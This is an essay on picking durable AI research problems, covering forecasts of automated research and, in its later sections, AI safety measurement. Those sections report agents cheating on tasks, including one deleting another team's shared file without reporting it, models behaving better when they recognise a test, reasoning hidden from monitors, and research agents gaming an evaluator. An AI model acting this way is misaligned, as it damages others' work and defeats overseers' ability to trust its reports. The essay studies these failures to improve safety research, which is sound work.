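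In a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argued that the leading companies had already adopted his approach by letting models run code. The 2026 proofs that a Lean program checked also fit this description. But if any LLM with a calculator counts as neurosymbolic, a researcher can learn very little about what to build next from the success of neurosymbolic systems. The researcher has to choose between having engineers design the symbolic part and having a model learn to write whatever symbols it needs.

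Recent evidence favours letting the model write its own symbolic parts. ARC Prize found that Astra described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Gemini 3.1 Pro rivalled the best classical planner without tools. Symbolic parts designed by people still have a clear advantage as checkers, because a proof checker applies the same rules to every proof. Marcus's remedy is therefore more convincing for applications that need guarantees than as a requirement for general ability.

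### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human-written text is running out as a source of progress, and that a system that imitates people has trouble going beyond what they know. They propose agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements, such as a student's exam results, instead of a person's opinion of the answer. Their main example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million by practising with a proof checker. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence.

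A related failure is that an LLM's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use. If the letting agency's employee corrects a mistake in March, the assistant will repeat it in April unless somebody has saved the correction for it. Continual learning means updating a model while it is in use without damaging what it has already learned.

Ordinary training methods are bad at this. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on a long series of small tasks. Its accuracy fell from as high as 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model, because the network had become worse at learning. Regularly resetting a few of its least-used units preserved its ability to learn. The experiment used much smaller networks than LLMs, and a series of new tasks rather than a single job that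 keeps growing.

A scaffold that keeps notes may be enough for a year of work, which would make continual learning unnecessary. The ARC-AGI-3 agents that Frieder describes never changed their parameters during a game. They recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files, and reread them later. Those games lasted hours, however, and written rules may not capture what an experienced letting agent has learned. A direct test would give one assistant a year of corrections as searchable notes, train another on the same corrections, and compare the two on new kinds of message.

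Learning from real outcomes also requires the right reward, since an agency that rewarded completed bookings would again teach its assistant to guess.

### New training principles

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the most general diagnosis when he told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, but has less judgement than one who practised for 100 hours and moved on. As evidence, he described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

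He thinks the field needs a new principle for learning from much less data, but he declined to describe the one he had in mind, so nobody outside his company can assess it. The reversal curse shows that changing what models have to predict can fix a failure that more data did not fix.

Public work on learning from little data is still small in scale. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on ARC-AGI-1's own puzzles, with the answers to the evaluation puzzles hidden. The run took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The approach is a good way to study the problem, but it scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2 and is far from a solution.

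Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Sutskever's claim, because the model learned most of the games in fewer actions than a typical person. However, it had first trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and developers may have trained it on similar games. Sutskever would probably reply that people also learn quickly in areas such as programming, for which evolution did not prepare them. The games don't test learning in such areas, so the remaining disagreement is about messy work in which a model can't learn the rules by trying a few low-stakes moves.

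### The case for more scale and reinforcement learning

Scaling optimists can fairly say that developers keep fixing the failures that others cite as reasons for a new approach. Models built by pretraining and reinforcement learning once failed almost completely at planning and ARC-AGI, but came to rival specialised software and people. The proofs concerning the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis are stronger evidence than any benchmark because they are new results.

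There is also reason to expect this progress to continue, because when a program can check the answers, a laboratory can give its models as much practice as it can pay for without asking people to write more examples. This is a limited form of the learning from experience that Silver and Sutton recommend, so success here also partly supports their view.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has moved a long way towards the optimists' view of how fast AI could advance. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates hardly changed in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is roughly the point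 at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| What the method extends | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
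| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each gain in general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match November's speed-up | February 2027 |

The forecasters' biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the historical rate. In August, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model.

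The acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. With 1.4, the same calculation puts the speed-up from AI at only 1.3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The agreement between forecasting methods is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because several of them use data from the same company.

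The forecasters' record is mixed too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace they predicted, and they later raised that figure to 75%. The condition about slowing down may also fail. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Anthropic has delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, and OpenAI has called for a slower pace.

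A researcher can account for this dispute without settling it. Suppose project B's problem has an 80% chance of persisting if the sceptics are right and a 10% chance if the optimists are. Someone who considers both views equally likely should use the average, 45%. Project B's score then falls from 0.77 to 0.43, slightly below project A's 0.5 if nothing else changes. Researchers who use only their own side's estimate will therefore overvalue long projects on supposedly permanent problems if they are sceptics, and undervalue them if they are optimists.

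### What changes when AI does the research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much research the company's own agents can do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

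OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks, raising the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 60% would lift the average from 36% to 57% without any agent improving. The doubling since March probably reflects both better models and better delegation.

AI agents' research judgement seems to lag behind their ability to carry out tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised this judgement. When discussing ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Checking also takes time. In October, OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated mathematics manuscripts because of a sign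 error that affected work depending on it, and revised 14 others on the same day.

If research is getting faster, waiting to start a project delays its completion by less than the length of the wait. Suppose a project needs 24 months of work at today's speed, and AI doubles the speed of research every year. A team that starts today finishes in about 15 months. A team that waits six months finishes less than three months after that, with about 12 months of work. It can also use the six months to find out whether the next model removes the problem.

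This advantage shrinks if agents can't speed up part of the work. If half of the project is watching how tenants behave over a year, and that has to come first, waiting six months delays the result by more than four and a half months. Researchers should therefore start slow data collection early, but they can often postpone work that is mostly writing and running code.

AI labour also changes the other guesses. It might double project B's chance of success to 0.4, but cut the chance that the problem still exists to 0.5 and the share that others would not supply to 0.4. The score would then fall from 0.77 to 0.48, because AI would make the work easier for other researchers too.

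### A frontier lab, an academic group and a small company

A frontier lab can change the pretraining data, training objective and rewards of a leading model, and its staff see the next model before anyone else, so they can better guess which problems will last. If a lab's chance of success at project A is 80% instead of 50%, project A's score rises to 0.8, narrowly beating project B. The lab also has far more AI labour. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that median use of Codex among its researchers grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. By October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a group of ten would spend about $6 million in 250 working days.

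Few academic groups could pay that, and they can't retrain a frontier model. If an academic group has a 10% chance of succeeding at project A, and the labs would supply 80% of the solution anyway, the project's score is 0.04. The group does better with questions that it can study using small models and that companies have little reason to study or publish on. It can train a model from scratch on data it fully knows, an approach that made the research on the reversal curse convincing, or run comparisons that would test LeCun's diagnosis separately from his remedy. The main risk is that a result from a small model won't carry over to a large one.

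The ARC contest shows that people outside the big labs can compete when strong open models are available. The winning solutions are open source and run offline, and Frieder ran the ARC-AGI-2 system in twelve hours on only four modest graphics cards. But somebody else had paid to train the underlying LLM, so the contest is better evidence that outsiders can compete in research on scaffolds and search than in research on new ways to pretrain.

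A small company usually has neither the money nor the time to bet on a new architecture, but it does have customers whose problems nobody else is studying. The national chain of letting agents could spend two months collecting unclear messages from tenants and building a test and a fix for them. Suppose the project's value is only 0.5 on the scale used for projects A and B, the problem has a 75% chance of outlasting the work, the work has a 70% chance of success, and 95% of the value would not come from anyone else. The score is about 0.25, a third of project B's. But project B takes two years, so the chain's project scores about four times as much per month of work.

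## Choosing safety problems that better models will not solve

How long a problem will last matters even more in safety research than in other work on LLMs. If general progress removes a failure, companies will fix it as they improve their products, and separate safety work mostly makes the fix happen sooner. A failure that persists despite progress can do more damage in more capable models. Such a problem scores well on three of the four factors in the formula for comparing research directions: it will still exist when the work is done, solving it becomes more valuable over time, and few people will solve it by accident.

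A passing failure still deserves attention if it could cause irreversible damage before better models fix it, such as deleting a company's records. But a safeguard in the scaffold can often prevent this damage until then, while a two-year research project would finish too late.

### Separating safety from capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a three-step method for checking whether a safety test measures anything besides general capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, which is easy to do if a safety test rewards any model that is larger or better trained.

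1. Run many models on ordinary capability tests, such as school mathematics and general knowledge. Rescale the scores on each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counts for more because its scores are more spread out.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores on which the models differ most. With z_ij as model i's rescaled score on test j, and w_j as the weight of that test, the model's capability score is w_1 z_i1 + w_2 z_i2 + … + w_b z_ib for b tests.
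3. Score the same models on a safety test, arranged so that higher means safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. This compares only the models' rank order. It is 100% if the more capable model is always safer, and −100% if it is always less safe.

For 26 chat models, the single capability score captured 70.8% of the variation across the capability tests. Ren and colleagues decided what counts as a high correlation by looking at pairs of tests meant to measure similar things. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American admissions tests, correlate at 81.5%, and the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

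| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
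| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A developer could therefore have improved the first four scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues describe the last two correlations as low, but they are strongly negative rather than close to zero, meaning that more capable models did worse on these tests. In 2024, these two tests therefore measured the problems that most needed separate work.

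The way researchers score a test can matter as much as its subject. One measure of calibration, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5%. Suppose one model is 60% confident on every yes-or-no question and right 60% of the time, and another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score (0.09 against 0.24, where lower is better) because it answers more questions correctly.

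### What a correlation can miss

A correlation across models doesn't show that capability causes the change. In this invented example, only one of the two developers trains its models carefully against cheating.

| Developer | Capability of its three models | Cheating rates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 75, 85, 95 | 4%, 5%, 4% |
| Careless | 50, 60, 70 | 40%, 41%, 40% |

Across all six models, the correlation between capability and not cheating is 79%. Among models from the same developer it is zero, so a better model from the careless developer would probably cheat as much as its last one. Researchers can check whether a correlation comes from differences between developers by comparing models from the same developer, or models of several sizes trained in the same way.

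A rank correlation also ignores the size of the improvement. If five successive models fail 30.0%, 29.8%, 29.6%, 29.4% and 29.2% of the time, the correlation is 100%, but at that rate the failure would persist for a very long time. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope.

The most serious problem is that the test may miss the real hazard. A model that lies when lying would help it achieve a goal could still get full marks on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. A high correlation between TruthfulQA scores and general capability is therefore a reason to distrust the test as a measure of honesty, not a reason to expect capable models to be honest. A low correlation doesn't make a test good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random scores, for example, would have a correlation near zero.

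The models in the study are also old. Queen and Zou found in their retests that some forms of sycophancy had faded and others had grown, a difference that a single correlation would not show. Ren and colleagues published their code, so researchers can repeat the calculation on current models before relying on the result.

### Cheating differs by developer

Some safety failures have become less common as models have improved, such as abandoning right answers and, in the best models, inventing citations. These need comparatively little separate research. Cheating on tasks needs more, because its frequency varies enormously even among recent, capable models.

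The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and the company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

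The rates in the table come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
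| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Scale is unlikely to explain this spread. Astra and Fable 5.2 are both among the most capable models, yet Fable cheated about five times as often. Sol is cheaper than Astra but cheated almost as rarely. Training choices are a more likely explanation, especially what developers reward and how well they catch shortcuts during reinforcement learning. If so, developers whose models cheat often could reduce cheating a great deal without waiting for larger models.

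The tracker can't show which choices made the difference, because the developers also use different data and architectures. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are also among the most capable, so anyone relying on a correlation across all 20 tested models could easily repeat the mistake in the two-developer example. A developer could settle the question by training one base model with several reward schemes. An outside researcher could do the same with a small open model and publish the result, which would help every company that doesn't know what its competitors did.

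Instructions alone are a weaker remedy. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, using three prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when given a prompt against cheating. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, as one would expect if the prompt were partly a patch.

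### Failures that grow with capability

A model may also cheat less because it has become better at recognising tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, but it exploited the flaws in a programming task that wasn't designed as a trap.

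peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It doesn't show that Gray Swan's figures are too low, since the two tests use different tasks, but it is a good reason to test models in settings that look like ordinary work. If recognising tests is an ability that improves with scale, tests that look artificial will become less informative just as models become more dangerous.

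Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The ability is useful, so developers have little commercial reason to remove it.

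This affects how well researchers can measure other failures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an LLM monitor to look for cheating in a model's reasoning and actions. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of runs and the monitor catches 90% of them, so the measured rate is 18%. If the next model cheats just as often but explains less of what it is doing, and the monitor catches only 45% of cases, the measured rate falls to 9%. Anyone who looked only at the measured rates would wrongly conclude that the newer model cheats less.

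The harm from cheating can grow even if the rate of cheating really falls. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect. If cheating fell from 20% of runs to 10% but each instance did five times the damage, the expected damage would be 2.5 times as great. Researchers should therefore weigh a failure by its likely consequences in future models as well as by how often it occurs.

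### Automated researchers and ten measured failures

Once a failure has a good test, AI may be able to do much of the work of fixing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and sent the model to a separate evaluator for scoring. It then posted the result for the other agents to read.

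The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers. The evaluator rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. On each safety benchmark, it measured the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that training had closed, the same quantity as R in the letting agency's fine-tuning example. It combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which rewards methods that help on all of them. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%, and a method that closed the whole gap on one but none on the other would score zero.

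| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool reply | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
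| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The agents mostly adapted known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own answers from cases where it had not given in. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to the part of the model's internal activity that controls refusal.

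The fixes generalised better than a narrow patch would. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, a test similar to holding out part of a family of tasks. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Models also improved in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The gains did not generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark.

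These results don't show that the same methods would work on today's best models. The larger models in that comparison had at most 14 billion parameters, and closing 96% of the gap on reward hacking in a two-billion-parameter model is weak evidence that the methods would stop an agent from deleting another team's files. The percentages also don't show which failures are harder to fix, because the target models and benchmarks differed. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could teach a model to cheat again.

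In a more realistic test, they had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The comparison favours Sonnet's solution, because Sonnet had spent those 60 hours improving that particular score. The comparison also covers only the ten failures.

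The study also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas. On all seven failures that the researchers tackled, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The researchers could not revise their ideas, though, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Still, five agents working for 48 hours cost only about $960, at the study's estimate of $4 an hour each and not counting the hardware for training.

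Researchers choosing a project should therefore expect others, or their agents, to produce many of the fixes for failures that have good benchmarks. A new project can add more by finding failures nobody has measured and building tests for them. Chen and colleagues recognise that their agents have nothing to optimise without such a test, and that experiments would be far slower for failures that appear only after days of work. Somebody also has to watch the agents, because a monitor confirmed that they cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, usually by resubmitting the same model and hoping to get a higher score by chance.

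### A change of priorities in interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking networks into meaningful components and working out how these interact to produce behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

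Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team increasingly had to investigate real incidents, such as models attacking outside computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions. It also expected models' written reasoning to become a less reliable guide to what they were doing.

Translating a model's internal activity into text had proved easier. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers learned a great deal from earlier tools, but the output was complex and hard to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to turn a list of internal numbers into a written description and the other to recover the numbers from that description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must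 have preserved much of the information.

In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method uncovered cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Such hidden reasoning can make a test of cheating misleading. But the method's training rewards recovering the numbers and doesn't directly require the description to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

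Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving problems that matter for making AGI go well, choosing those where it has an advantage over others.

Two teams changing course doesn't show that full understanding is impossible, and some recent work is more hopeful. Many researchers had stopped studying individual neurons because each one seemed to mix unrelated concepts, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that they misread this evidence, and that most neurons are understandable even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at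 most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This work makes full understanding look less remote, though understanding single neurons is still far from explaining how a whole network reaches a decision.

The change of priorities still seems sensible for Anthropic. Unlike most outside researchers, its staff can look inside the newest Claude models, and the problem they chose is getting worse as models improve. An academic group working with open models has no product to monitor this month, so it can more easily take the time to find out whether readable neurons lead to the fuller understanding that Anthropic's team now treats as secondary.
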